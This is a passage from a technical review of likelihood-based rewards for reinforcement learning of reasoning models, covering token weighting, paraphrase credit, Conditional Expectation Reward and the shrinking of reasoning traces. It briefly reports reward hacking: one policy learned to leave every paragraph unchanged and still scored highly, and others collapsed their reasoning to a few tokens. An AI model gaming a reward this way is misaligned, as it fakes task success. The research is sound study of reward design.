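| Mean token probability | 0.767 | 0.783 | 0.725 |
| Mean after clipping | 0.767 | 0.725 | 0.717 |
| Weighted score | 0.699 | 0.507 | 0.452 |
| Weighted score after clipping | 0.664 | 0.341 | 0.307 |

The plain mean now ranks the muddled trace first. The standard deviation is 0.25 for "8" and 0.05 for each of the other five tokens, so weighting by standard deviation raises the share of "8" from a sixth of the total to half, and trace A moves ahead. But clipping alone also corrects the ranking, by removing much of the variation in the easy tokens. Showing that weighting helps therefore requires testing the two changes separately.

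### A correction that cancels

Weighting also helps with tokens that are easy to predict only because of the reference tokens before them, such as "Messi" after "Lionel". The probability of "Messi" hardly varies between reasoning traces, so the token gets little weight.

Xu and colleagues proposed two further corrections for this problem. The first multiplies the later token's probability by

p + (1 − p)(1 − e^(−γd))

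where p is the probability of the earlier token, d is the distance between the two tokens, and γ controls how fast the penalty fades. If "Lionel" has a probability of 0.1 and γ is 0.5, the factor is 0.45 for the next token and 0.93 for the token five places later. This becomes expensive to compute when many tokens vary, so they suggest subtracting each token's log-probability with the trace masked instead:

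Rᵢ = Σ w(σⱼ) · [log pᵢⱼ − log p₀ⱼ]

This formula comes from the original version of the method, which used log-probabilities. Here p₀ⱼ is the probability of token j with the trace masked.

The correction that takes less compute probably has no effect. As written, neither the weights nor p₀ⱼ depends on the rollout, so the subtraction cancels under GRPO, the algorithm used in the paper, like any other no-reasoning baseline. The factor that takes more compute depends on the trace, so it wouldn't cancel.

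### Where weighting should help most

Xu and colleagues argue that dilution is worse when only a small share of the reference tokens reflect the reasoning, so weighting should help most then. A calculation supports this. Suppose a fraction f of the tokens depend on the reasoning, and every token's probability also varies independently by the same amount for unrelated reasons. Scoring only the tokens that depend on the reasoning would raise the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 1/√f, which is 1.4 if f is a half, 3.2 if it is a tenth and 10 if it is a hundredth.

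If a trace's style shifts all the tokens together, averaging over more tokens doesn't reduce the noise, and the factor is 1/f. Weights used in practice will help less, because the trainer has to estimate which tokens depend on the reasoning.

### How much did weighting improve the trained policy?

In the original ParaRev experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model and had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet compare its revisions with GPT-4o's. With GPT-4o as judge, the model's revisions won 43.8% of comparisons before training, 47.9% after training with the unweighted reward and 51.8% after training with R3. With Claude as judge, the figures were 48.6%, 51.0% and 58.8%. The researchers say that R3 improved the model up to 4.25 times as much as the unweighted reward did, but that ratio comes from Claude's judgments, and the ratio from GPT-4o's is about 2.

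They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on FinQA, a dataset of numerical questions about financial reports. Its first-attempt accuracy rose from 61.7% to 63.0% with the unweighted reward and to 67.1% with R3. Training with a reward from an answer checker raised it to 68.0%, only 0.9 points more than R3, which doesn't use a checker.

Later experiments with Qwen3-14B let us separate the effects of the method's parts. They used ParaRev and RaR-Medicine, a set of medical questions with written answers. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

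| Reward and filters | ParaRev (%) | RaR-Medicine (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | 54.3 | 52.3 |
| With clipping | 55.1 | 53.4 |
| With clipping and token weighting | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Also filtering questions by token variation | 59.8 | 55.7 |
| Full method, including the rubric filter | 63.7 | 57.6 |

The first filter drops questions where even the most variable tenth of the reference tokens change little in likelihood between rollouts. The rubric filter uses another model to judge the policy's responses against a list of requirements, and skips a question if every response to it fails basic requirements.

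Weighting contributed 2.7 of the 13.7 points gained on ParaRev and 0.8 of the 7.6 points on RaR-Medicine. The filters contributed more than twice as much on both datasets, although adding the parts in a different order might divide the gains differently. Xu and colleagues also tested clipping and weighting on two other datasets. Weighting added 1.4 points on ContractNLI, which is about the contents of contracts, and 0.4 points on FinQA.

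These gains are small compared with the likely noise. The original ParaRev test set has about 240 paragraphs, so a win rate of 58% has a margin of error of about 6 points. Weighting helped on all four datasets, which is somewhat reassuring because this would happen by chance only one time in 16 if weighting had no effect.

Much of R3's original gain on FinQA may have come from comparing it with a weak baseline. R3 scored 67.1% in both sets of experiments, but the unweighted reward scored 63.0% in the first and 66.8% in the second, so R3's lead shrank from 4.1 points to 0.3. The original method summed log-probabilities, while the later unweighted reward averaged token probabilities. If the model was otherwise the same, weighting explains little of the original lead.

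Weighting may be more useful for speeding up training. On ParaRev, the policy trained with the mean token probability reached its best performance after 288 steps, and the policy trained with R3 reached the same level after 96. The figures were 256 and 128 on RaR-Medicine, 320 and 208 on ContractNLI, and 384 and 320 on FinQA. R3 also includes clipping, so weighting may not account for all of the speedup. The smaller speedup on FinQA fits the calculation above, since its answers are short and have fewer irrelevant tokens.

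But R3 also made performance collapse slightly earlier when the researchers trained without the filters. They think weighting can amplify small differences in reward between rollouts when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. On ParaRev, one policy trained without the rubric filter learned to leave every paragraph unchanged and still received high rewards.

The rubric judgments helped only as a filter. Adding them to the reward instead, with equal weight, lowered the win rates to 54.6% on ParaRev and 52.1% on RaR-Medicine, below those of R3 alone. So the full method depends on a judge to prevent a failure that the likelihood reward allows.

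### Weighting tokens by meaning

A trainer could instead identify important tokens by their meaning. *MARS* (Bakman, Tao and colleagues, 2024) does this to estimate whether a model's own answer is correct. In the answer "Mars is known as the Red Planet", "Mars" answers the question and the rest mostly repeats it, so "Mars" should count for more.

Their score for an answer of L tokens is a product of token probabilities, each raised to a power:

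score = Π pₗ^(wₗ), with wₗ = 1/(2L) + uₗ/2

Half of the total weight is therefore divided equally among all tokens, and the other half depends on each token's importance, uₗ. To measure a phrase's importance, the researchers remove it and use a model trained to grade answers to estimate how much the meaning changes. They then divide the phrase's importance equally among its tokens. A smaller model, with 110 million parameters, is trained on the results to estimate every token's importance in a single pass.

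The importance values are very uneven by design. They come from a softmax, a function that turns scores into shares, with a temperature of 0.01. At this temperature, a phrase that scores 0.05 higher than another gets about 150 times as much importance. If "8 minutes" is the most important phrase in the tank reference, "8" and "minutes" would each get a weight of about 0.33, and the other four tokens would get about 0.08 each.

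Bakman and colleagues didn't use these weights as a training reward, but a trainer could compute them once for each reference before training. The policy's rollouts couldn't change them, so the number would keep its weight even if every trace got it wrong. The weights would probably have missed the full stop in the ParaRev example, though. Xu and colleagues rejected weighting by meaning for this kind of reason, and because it relies on another model's judgment.

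### Weighting tokens by difficulty

*Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) gives more weight to tokens to which the policy assigns low probability without reasoning. If a token has probability p with an empty trace, its weight is either 1/p or −log p.

Weighting tokens by 1/p is much more vulnerable to unusual wording than weighting them by −log p. In the original tank example, "8" has a probability of 0.2 without reasoning and "minutes" has 0.9. Their 1/p weights are 5 and 1.1, while their −log p weights are 1.61 and 0.11, so the logarithm gives the easy word almost no weight. An odd synonym with a probability of 0.001 has a 1/p weight of 1,000, which is 200 times that of "8", but its −log p weight is 6.9, only about four times that of "8".

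They trained three models on 200,000 general questions and answers, using GRPO and the same clipping at the no-reasoning baseline as RLPR. These are the overall scores they report for nine benchmarks:

| Training method | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on the references | 36.4 | 40.0 | 46.0 |
| Mean token probability | 35.7 | 43.7 | 50.8 |
| Geometric mean | 37.3 | 47.0 | 54.9 |
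| 1/p weights | 38.0 | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| −log p weights | 39.9 | 46.3 | 56.2 |

(For the Llama models, these overall scores are about 2 points higher than the plain averages of the nine benchmark scores, but the order of the methods is the same.)

The −log p weights beat the mean token probability by 2.6 to 5.4 points. The unweighted geometric mean beats both weighted rewards on Mistral and beats the 1/p weights on the larger Llama model, although Wang and colleagues write that weighted rewards consistently do best. Much of the improvement may therefore come from making low-probability tokens matter more, which the geometric mean also does. Wang and colleagues didn't compare their method with R3, so it isn't clear whether weighting tokens by difficulty or by variation works better.

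Other recent methods choose where to apply reinforcement learning rather than how to weight the tokens of a reference answer. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives more credit to tokens in the policy's own solution where the policy's two most likely choices were close in probability. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to a small set of selected tokens and ordinary next-token prediction to the rest.

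### Style also varies

A token's probability can vary between traces because of wording as well as reasoning, and R3 cannot distinguish the two causes. In the earlier example, trace E scored higher than D although it was less likely to lead to a right answer. The probability of "8" was 0.4 after D and 0.5 after E, and the probability of "minutes" was 0.5 after D and 0.9 after E. The standard deviations are 0.05 for "8" and 0.20 for "minutes", so with proportional weights and no clipping, R3 would give "minutes" four times as much weight as "8", and E's lead would grow from 0.25 to 0.34.

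As with the unweighted rewards, this is most likely to happen on questions that the policy already answers well.

### Rare successes and small groups

If every trace gives the right number a probability of 0.01, R3 gives that token no weight. This is harmless, because a token whose probability is the same after every trace cancels from the advantage whatever its weight. A problem arises when only one trace makes progress. If the number has a probability of 0.2 after one of 16 traces and 0.01 after the rest, its standard deviation is only 0.046, slightly less than that of the style tokens in the six-token example. A −log p weight would be much larger, because the number was hard to predict without reasoning.

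Clipping makes this worse, since an increase from 0.001 to 0.04 doesn't change the reward. The original version of the method also drops a question if none of its rollouts makes the hardest tokens likely enough. This saves computation, but the policy can't learn from a question while the filter excludes it.

Small groups also make the weights noisy. For a normal distribution, an estimate of the standard deviation has a typical error of about 18% with 16 rollouts and 41% with four. Rare successes are a bigger problem. If one trace in ten reaches the right result, a group of 16 has no such trace 19% of the time, and a group of four has none 66% of the time. In those groups, the most important token may get almost no weight.

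Each rollout also helps set the weights that determine its own reward. An unusual trace increases the weight of the tokens on which it differs from the others, whether or not those tokens matter. RLOO's gradient estimate is then no longer strictly unbiased. Computing each rollout's weights from only the other rollouts could reduce the problem.

### One reference, one wording

All of these weights apply to a single stored answer. To see how much the choice of reference matters, Xu and colleagues replaced the human references with answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The full method's win rate fell from 63.7% to 57.4% on ParaRev and from 57.6% to 55.1% on RaR-Medicine. The human references may have been better answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

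The overlap between the policy's answers and the references, measured by ROUGE-L, a score based on shared word sequences, rose from 56.4 to 61.7 on ParaRev during training with the full method, compared with 77.2 when the reward was word overlap itself. On ContractNLI, it rose from 38.1 to 46.2, compared with 76.4. This is good evidence that the policy didn't improve mainly by copying the references' wording. It is less informative about the traces, which are what the reward compares.

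A correct trace that ends with "480 seconds" still gets a low reward if the reference is "8 minutes". Weighting may lower it further, because "8" and "minutes" are the tokens that this trace makes less likely.

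## How can correct answers in other words be credited?

Averaging, baselines and token weights all score a single reference wording. A trainer could instead list several acceptable wordings, or use the policy's own answers to estimate which wordings mean the same thing.

### Do paraphrases get too little credit?

Gupta and Joshi conclude that probability rewards still give correct paraphrases too little credit. They base this on an experiment in *DARL* (2026), in which Huang, Lin and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, reword each reference answer in three ways without changing its meaning. The *DARL* team removed duplicates, checked a random 2,000 rewordings by hand and found all of them valid.

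During training, the researchers sampled eight responses at each step, replaced the answers with these rewordings and averaged the log-probabilities. They did this for a policy trained with RLPR and for one trained with their own method, DARL, which adds a small bonus for varied answers. DARL's policy gave the rewordings a higher probability, although they plot the difference without giving its size.

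This is weak evidence for the survey's claim, because it measures what the trained policy would write, not whether a good trace gets too little reward. A policy that always writes "8 minutes" gives "eight minutes" a probability near zero, but its reasoning still gets full credit. DARL's policy also gave the original references a higher probability than RLPR's did. If RLPR had overfitted to the references' wording, as Huang and colleagues argue, I would expect the opposite.

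In one of their examples, a question asks for the wavelength of a photon, and the reference is "154.55 nm". RLPR's policy answers "155 nm" and DARL's answers "1.55e-7 m". Both are closer than the reference to the value computed with precise constants, 154.98 nm, but no correct trace would make the digits "154.55" likely.

The survey's conclusion is probably right, since different wordings compete for a fixed total probability. To measure how much this affects rewards, researchers could take responses that humans marked correct and compare the rewards of those that use the reference's wording with the rewards of those that don't.

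### A bonus for varied answers

DARL's bonus doesn't do much to solve the problem. Let r(y\*) be the mean token probability of the reference and r(y) that of the policy's own answer. The reward is

0.99 · r(y\*) + 0.01 · Δ, where Δ = r(y\*) − r(y)

and the second term counts only if Δ is positive and at most a tenth of r(y\*). The bonus is therefore never more than 0.1% of the reference's score. It is also zero whenever the policy prefers its own wording to the reference's. After a trace that ends with 480, "480 seconds" is more likely than "8 minutes", so the correct paraphrase earns nothing extra.

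Huang and colleagues nevertheless report that DARL beats RLPR by 9.5 points on average across seven tests of logic, programming and writing. Their own experiments suggest that the bonus explains only part of this lead:

| Test | RLPR, main comparison (%) | DARL without the bonus (%) | DARL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoLogic (logic puzzles in English) | 31.9 | 42.4 | 43.9 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 59.1 | 67.7 | 73.2 |
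| WritingBench (writing) | 67.5 | 67.5 | 70.9 |

Without the bonus, DARL's reward is the mean token probability, yet DARL still beats RLPR by more than 10 points on AutoLogic, so some other difference in training or evaluation must account for that gap. The bonus adds 1.5 points on AutoLogic and 5.5 on HumanEval+, or nine of its 164 problems.

### The grader can change the result

The grader, the program or model that marks the final test answers, also determines which wordings count as correct. Gupta and Joshi warn that the same method scores differently in papers with different graders, and cite RLPR and DARL as examples. Yu and colleagues graded with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and added GPT-4.1 for TheoremQA and Minerva. Huang and colleagues name a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as their grader for everything except writing.

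But in the January 2026 version of DARL, the scores of earlier methods on the six tests that the two papers share are identical to those in the RLPR paper, apart from one figure. It looks as though Huang and colleagues copied them. If so, these two papers don't show a grader effect, and DARL may have had a different grader from the methods it beat. (The survey cites a later conference version, which may differ.)

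Common mathematics checkers can still reject correct answers written in a different form. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equal to the reference. Two configurations of a single library disagreed on about half of the answers. Another study found that the method of extracting the answer from a response can change scores on MATH by up to 10 points.

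This matters especially for methods that credit paraphrases. A strict grader favors policies that have learned the dataset's wording, so a policy trained with a reward that accepts other wordings could reason better and still score lower. Testing each policy with both a strict and a lenient grader would show how much of the difference in scores comes from wording.

### Scoring several wordings

The most direct remedy is to score several correct strings after each trace. Zhou and colleagues tried this with VeriFree. To build a set of equivalent answers for each problem, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 12,000 mathematics problems, sampled its answers, and kept those that a rule-based checker marked correct. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with VeriFree, once on the original references and once on the extended sets.

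They report that the extra answers slightly improved results on four mathematics tests, which they plot without giving numbers. They consider the reliance on one reference a minor limitation, and argue that one is enough because a pretrained model already has a general understanding of correctness that isn't tied to one format.

I don't think the experiment supports such a broad conclusion. Mathematical answers have few common wordings, and the experiment could include only those that a rule-based checker recognizes. Questions in law or medicine, whose answers can be phrased in many more ways, would be a harder test. And even if the policy has learned that "8/5" and "1.6" are equal, a reward that scores only "8/5" doesn't use that knowledge.

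### Sum, average or maximum?

Zhou and colleagues don't explain how they combined the probabilities of the different answers, though the choice can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example, trace D gives "8 minutes", "8 min", "eight minutes" and "480 seconds" a probability of 0.2 each, while trace E gives "8 minutes" 0.45 and "8 min" 0.05. A third trace, H, always leads to a right answer, with a probability of 0.97 for "8 minutes" and 0.01 for each of the other three wordings.

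| Reward | Trace D | Trace E | Trace H |
|---|---|---|---|
| "8 minutes" only | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Sum over the four wordings | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Average over the four wordings | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Maximum over the four wordings | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Average of the logarithms | −1.61 | −∞ | −3.46 |

The sum of the four listed answers' likelihoods is the probability that the policy writes one of them, so it equals the expected reward from a checker that accepts all four. Averaging the likelihoods instead ranks traces the same way, and GRPO computes the same advantages from either. Under RLOO, however, averaging gives a question with ten listed wordings a tenth of the weight that summing would.

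The maximum still prefers E to D, because it ignores the total probability D gives to correct answers. Averaging logarithms is worse, because it penalizes a trace for making any listed wording unlikely, so it ranks D above H even though H is always right. Training with the log-probability reward on one randomly chosen wording at each step has the same problem on average. Adding up the probabilities before taking the logarithm avoids this problem.

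Adding up mean token probabilities makes less sense, since they aren't the chances of separate events. Taking the maximum is more natural, but it favors wordings with many easily predicted tokens. In the tank example, "8 minutes" scored 0.775 after the correct trace A and 0.5 after the muddled trace B, while "It takes 8 minutes to fill" scored 0.850 and 0.767. If the list includes both wordings, the longer one has the maximum score after either trace, so the gap between the traces shrinks from 0.275 to 0.083.

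The list can be incomplete as long as it covers the answers after different traces about equally well. Without "480 seconds", the sums for D and E are 0.60 and 0.50, which is still the right order. If "eight minutes" is missing too, they are 0.40 and 0.50, and the worse trace scores higher again.

A language model can write such lists of rewordings with little compute. Since Huang and colleagues found no errors in 2,000 rewordings, the true error rate is probably below about 0.15%. But a valid rewording that the policy would never write adds almost nothing to the sum. The list may also miss valid answers, since a model told to rephrase "8 minutes" may not produce "480 seconds". Each additional wording must also be scored after every trace.

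A trainer could instead rewrite every reference in one standard form and describe that form in the prompt. If the prompt asks for three significant figures and nanometers, "154.55 nm" becomes "155 nm", the answer a correct trace would lead to. The policy can then learn the expected wording, and scoring takes no more compute than before. This should work well for numbers, units and dates, but a sentence of explanation has no obvious standard form.

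### Conditional Expectation Reward

Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, propose a reward that doesn't need a list. Imagine that the policy answers a question many times, and keep only the attempts that ended with a particular answer y. The Conditional Expectation Reward (CER) of y is the average probability of the reference after those traces:

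CER(y) = E[π(y\* | x, z) | the policy answered y]

The idea is that if "480 seconds" tends to follow the same traces as "8 minutes", it probably deserves credit.

Nobody can average over every possible trace, so the trainer uses a sample of M traces. Let rⱼ be the probability of the reference after trace j, and wⱼ the probability of answer y after the same trace. By Bayes' rule, traces that are more likely to lead to y should count for more, which gives

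CER(y) ≈ Σ wⱼrⱼ / Σ wⱼ

The rollouts from ordinary training can serve as the sample, so the policy doesn't have to generate any more. But it must score the reference and every distinct answer after every trace, which takes up to 272 scores per question with 16 rollouts.

Suppose the policy has written three traces for the tank question, which give these probabilities:

| Answer | Trace 1 | Trace 2 | Trace 3 |
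|---|---|---|---|
| "8 minutes" (reference) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| "480 seconds" (right) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "12 minutes" (wrong) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The two answers that differ from the reference then score as follows:

- **"480 seconds":** (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) / (0.4 + 0.5) = 0.489
- **"12 minutes":** (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.130

An exact-match checker would give both answers zero. CER scores the right answer almost four times as high as the wrong one, without any rule about minutes and seconds. The reference itself scores 0.482, slightly less than its paraphrase.

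### The same objective but a different update

Xiao and colleagues prove that the expected value of CER equals the probability of an exact match. The two are equal because averaging the reference's probability within each group of attempts, and then across the groups, gives the overall average. In the example, that average is (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.367 for both CER and exact match. CER can therefore credit "480 seconds" only by lowering the rewards of other answers, and here it lowers the reference's reward from 1 to 0.482.

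This seems to imply that CER can't credit paraphrases at all. If two objectives are equal for every possible policy, so are their gradients, and training on either should have the same effect. But the gradient of CER's expected value has two parts:

E[CER(y) · ∇ log π(z, y | x)] + E[∇ CER(y)]

The first part makes answers with high rewards more likely. The second accounts for how the rewards change with the policy. An exact-match reward doesn't depend on the policy, so it has no second part. Xiao and colleagues leave out the second part by treating CER as a fixed number when they compute the update.

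These are the advantages in the example after subtracting the average reward of 0.367:

| Answer | Advantage with exact match | Advantage with CER |
|---|---|---|
| "8 minutes" | +0.633 | +0.115 |
| "480 seconds" | −0.367 | +0.122 |
| "12 minutes" | −0.367 | −0.237 |

CER encourages the paraphrase, which exact match discourages as much as the wrong answer. CER can do this only because training omits part of the true gradient of its objective. The omitted part would cancel the benefit, because making "480 seconds" more likely takes probability away from "8 minutes" and so lowers the score of every answer. The theorem therefore provides little assurance about what the policy will learn.

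### Wordings that follow different traces

CER measures whether two answers follow the same traces, which isn't the same as having the same meaning. Suppose instead that the wording depends on the units used in the calculation:

| Answer | Trace 1, in minutes | Trace 2, in seconds | Trace 3, wrong | CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "8 minutes" (reference) | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.853 |
| "480 seconds" (right) | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.020 |
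| "12 minutes" (wrong) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.145 |

Now the wrong answer gets about seven times as much reward as the right one. "480 seconds" occurs only after trace 2, so its CER is the reference's probability after that trace, which is also the reward VeriFree would give. Exact match would at least give both answers the same reward.

This could be common, because many traces state the final answer just before the policy writes it again, so the wording is nearly fixed. CER should help most when the trace leaves the wording open, for example when the policy might write either "No" or a full sentence.

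In an example from Xiao and colleagues, the question is whether quantum physics is deterministic, and the reference is "No". The policy's 16 answers include ten different wordings, such as "No, quantum physics is not deterministic". CER gives all of them a positive reward, while an exact-match checker would reward only "No".

However, the reference was fairly likely after most of the 16 traces, so almost any answer would have had a positive score. The example also contains no wrong answer for comparison. The longer answers tended to get lower rewards, so training on this group would probably still push the policy toward short answers, though less strongly than exact match would.

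A long answer is also unlikely to occur after any trace other than the one that produced it. Its estimate then depends almost entirely on that trace, and CER again becomes the sequence probability of the reference. The method may therefore help least with full-sentence answers, which have the most possible wordings.

### Should 13 get credit when the answer is 14?

In another example, the question is how many positive multiples of 7 below 1,000 end in 3. The correct answer is 14. CER gave 0.752 to 14, 0.313 to 13 and 0.00004 to 94. Xiao and colleagues attribute the higher score for 13 than for 94 to 13 being numerically close to 14.

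But the formula doesn't compare numbers. The answer 13 scores well because it follows traces that also make 14 likely. The multiples run from 63 to 973 in steps of 70, and (973 − 63) / 70 = 13, so a policy that doesn't count the first one gets 13. Its reasoning is almost entirely correct, while the answer 94 probably comes from a much worse trace.

The update makes the trace more likely, which is useful here, especially if no rollout reaches 14. But it also makes the written answer more likely, which is an error because 13 is wrong. By the theorem, the average reward roughly equals the rate of exact matches, so training encourages 13 as long as the policy writes 14 less than about 31% of the time, and discourages it above that rate. This limits the damage if the policy improves, but on a hard question the policy could spend a long time learning to make the same mistake.

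A careless mistake can even score higher than the reference. Suppose that in the first CER example the policy writes "9 minutes" 10% of the time after trace 1, instead of some of its answers in seconds, and never after the other traces. "9 minutes" then has a CER of 0.6, the highest of any answer. Xiao and colleagues prove only that an exact match scores at least the average.

One possible fix is to use CER for the reasoning tokens and leave the answer tokens out of the update. That would keep the credit for a nearly correct trace without training the policy to write 13. But for a measured quantity, credit for a nearby answer is often right, as with "155 nm" and "154.55 nm". CER does not distinguish such quantities from answers that must be exact.

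### Does it improve training?

Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using RLOO and 16 rollouts per question. One training set had 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics, and the other had 7,500 competition mathematics problems. The table shows average scores on six tests, four in mathematics and two with multiple-choice questions from many fields.

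| Reward | General data, 4B | General data, 8B | Mathematics, 4B | Mathematics, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.8 | 38.9 | 30.8 | 38.9 |
| Exact match | 46.5 | 49.5 | 40.5 | 44.7 |
| Rules | 47.6 | 51.7 | 47.7 | 51.1 |
| Trained verifier | 47.7 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 50.3 |
| VeriFree | 44.9 | 48.4 | 45.5 | 48.5 |
| CER | 48.7 | 52.3 | 47.6 | 50.8 |
| Average of rules and CER | 49.0 | 52.5 | 48.2 | 51.4 |

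CER beat exact match and VeriFree in all four settings. It scored slightly higher than the rules on general data and slightly lower on mathematics, where rules can match most equivalent answers. The differences between CER and the rules are at most 1.1 points and could easily be chance, since each method has only one score.

Much of CER's gain over exact match on mathematics (7.1 and 6.1 points) may come from using a graded reward rather than from crediting other wordings. VeriFree, which gives no credit to other wordings, also beat exact match there, by 5.0 and 3.8 points.

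Comparing sample sizes on the general data is more informative. With one trace (M = 1), the answer's probability cancels from the formula, leaving only the reference's probability after that trace. If the trace is the rollout's own, the reward is the same as VeriFree's, but without VeriFree's additional training on the reference. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 46.4 with one trace, about the same as with exact match. Its score rose to 48.0 with four traces and 48.7 with 16, so comparing answers across traces seems to help. However, training took 67.4 hours with 16 traces, compared with 57.5 with the trained verifier and 45.2 with exact match.

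None of this directly tests whether CER credits paraphrases. The mathematics tests use a rule-based checker and the others take a letter as the answer, so the policy never has to phrase an answer freely. A better test would score human-graded responses with both CER and the plain sequence probability, especially if it counted how often a correct paraphrase gets less reward than a wrong answer.

Comparing scores across papers can't settle this either. Before any training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 51.9% on MMLU-Pro for Xiao and colleagues and 59.8% for Zhou and colleagues. The two groups sampled answers with different settings, which may explain part of the gap, but the gap is much larger than CER's lead over the rules or the trained verifier.

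## Does the reward favour short reasoning?

When trainers compare rollouts of the same question, much of the effect of the reference answer's length cancels because every rollout shares that reference, but the effect of the reasoning trace's length doesn't cancel because traces vary in length. Suppose two traces reason equally well, one in 200 tokens and the other in 400, and each extra trace token lowers the reference's log-probability by 0.002 nats. The shorter trace then scores 0.4 nats higher. If these are the only two rollouts, GRPO gives the shorter one an advantage of +1 and the longer one −1, the same advantages they would get if only the shorter one were correct.

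### How far the traces shrank

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tracked average trace length in their comparison of reward formulas. The table lists the lengths in tokens, with Llama first and Qwen second.

| Dataset | Before training | Log-probability | Mean token probability | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (short answers) | 327 / 222 | 299 / 381 | 320 / 420 | 314 / 429 |
| DeepScaleR (short answers) | 355 / 218 | 437 / 533 | 336 / 460 | 340 / 481 |
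| NuminaProof (proofs) | 474 / 226 | 9 / 5 | 9 / 10 | 470 / 225 |
| Alpaca (mostly long answers) | 134 / 84 | 14 / 17 | 9 / 15 | 59 / 17 |

These figures include formatting, which seems to take up about five tokens, so a nine-token trace contains almost no reasoning.

On short answers, the log-probability reward shortened reasoning traces early in training, but their length later recovered. On proofs, the traces shrank to about ten tokens and stayed there. The policy was then in effect learning to write the reference directly after the question, which explains why its perplexity matched that of supervised training without reasoning.

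This collapse also happens without the logarithm. The mean token probability reduced traces on proofs to 9 or 10 tokens, although it caused no early dip on short answers. The sequence probability didn't shorten traces on proofs, but only because the policy learned almost nothing from it. On Alpaca, where the policy could learn from some of the references, the sequence probability shortened Qwen's traces from 84 tokens to 17.

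The short-answer and long-answer experiments differed in other ways too. The main short-answer runs used more rollouts per question, but log-probability training with only four rollouts still ended with traces of 284 to 430 tokens. The short-answer runs also had a weak penalty for drifting from the original model, which may have helped preserve the traces. The main long-answer runs had no such penalty.

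### Why the logarithm can penalize long traces

To find the source of the early dip, Kwiatkowski and colleagues sampled 1,000 traces from the original Llama model for each of 100 questions and measured the correlation between a trace's length and the score the reference received after that trace.

On proofs, the correlation between length and log-probability was slightly positive when all traces were pooled, but clearly negative within individual questions. Only the within-question correlation affects group-relative advantages. The pooled correlation can hide the pressure toward short traces if, for example, the questions with long traces also have predictable proofs.

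On MATH, the log-probability again had a negative correlation with length within questions, but the sequence probability had a slightly positive one. An invented example shows how taking the logarithm can reverse the sign. Suppose the reference has a probability of 0.05 after every short trace. Half of the long traces find the answer and give it a probability of 0.6, while the other half commit to a wrong number and give the reference a probability of 0.0001. The long traces then have a higher average probability than the short ones, but a lower average log-probability.

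| | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Average log-probability | −3.0 | −4.9 |
| Average log-probability if 0.0001 becomes 0.01 | −3.0 | −2.6 |

The long traces are much better on average, but the logarithm penalizes their confident mistakes so heavily that the short ones get the higher reward.

The last row suggests why traces might recover. The training also teaches the policy to write the reference after bad traces, so the policy becomes less certain of its wrong answers. The penalty for a mistake then shrinks, and long traces score higher again. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that log-probability training makes the policy less confident when it is wrong, but they didn't test whether this causes the recovery.

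### Keeping the traces long has a cost

The researchers tried three ways to stop the collapse. One was a stronger KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving its probabilities away from those of the original model. Another was a penalty on short traces:

penalty = r × min(|z| − l₀, 0)

Here |z| is the trace's length in tokens and l₀ is a threshold, which they set at 100, 150, 300 or 500. A trace above the threshold is not penalised, and a shorter one loses r for each token it falls below the threshold. They chose r by dividing the rise in reward by the fall in trace length over roughly the first 40 training steps, so that the penalty would about cancel the reward the policy gained by shortening its traces.

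Both penalties kept the traces longer, but the reference became less likely than it was without them. This doesn't prove that the reasoning itself did harm, because the KL penalty may also have slowed the policy in learning to write proofs. The value of r was probably too high, because part of the early rise in reward came from the policy learning to write the references, not from shorter traces.

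The third remedy was a warm start. At the beginning of training, the model assigned the reference a higher likelihood directly after the question than after a trace it had written. The researchers therefore generated traces from the original model and trained it to predict the reference after each trace, but not the trace itself. They then started reinforcement learning from the resulting model.

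With the warm start, Llama's traces on proofs still shrank, but they settled at around 100 to 200 tokens. Part of the pressure toward short traces therefore came from the model not being used to having a trace before a proof. The policy's perplexity still only matched that of supervised training, so the remaining traces took time to generate without measurably raising the likelihood of the proofs.

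### Why don't traces help with proofs?

Kwiatkowski and colleagues say they have no complete explanation, but they discuss several possibilities. One is that the format is unfamiliar. Another is that training on the reference may overpower the reinforcement learning because the model isn't used to writing long proofs. If so, a model that had already learned to write proofs should keep its reasoning. The warm start also gives the model practice writing proofs, so its partial success is consistent with both explanations and doesn't show which is right.

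Long traces may also take longer to learn, because the reward comes only at the end and it is harder to work out which of 400 tokens deserve credit than which of ten. If so, short traces should do better at first and long ones should catch up, as happened on short answers. But this doesn't explain why only the logarithmic rewards caused a dip there. Under this explanation, the penalty on short traces should also have helped by giving the long ones time to improve.

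Another possibility is that the network reasons internally while it processes a long answer, whereas a one-number answer leaves it no time to do so. If so, traces should become less useful as references get longer. The researchers suggest testing this on datasets whose answers range from short to long.

A simpler explanation is that a proof already contains its reasoning. The policy sees all the earlier correct lines when it predicts each line of the reference, so a trace written beforehand can add little. For MATH, the researchers discarded the worked solutions and kept only the final answers, so the policy had to supply the reasoning itself.

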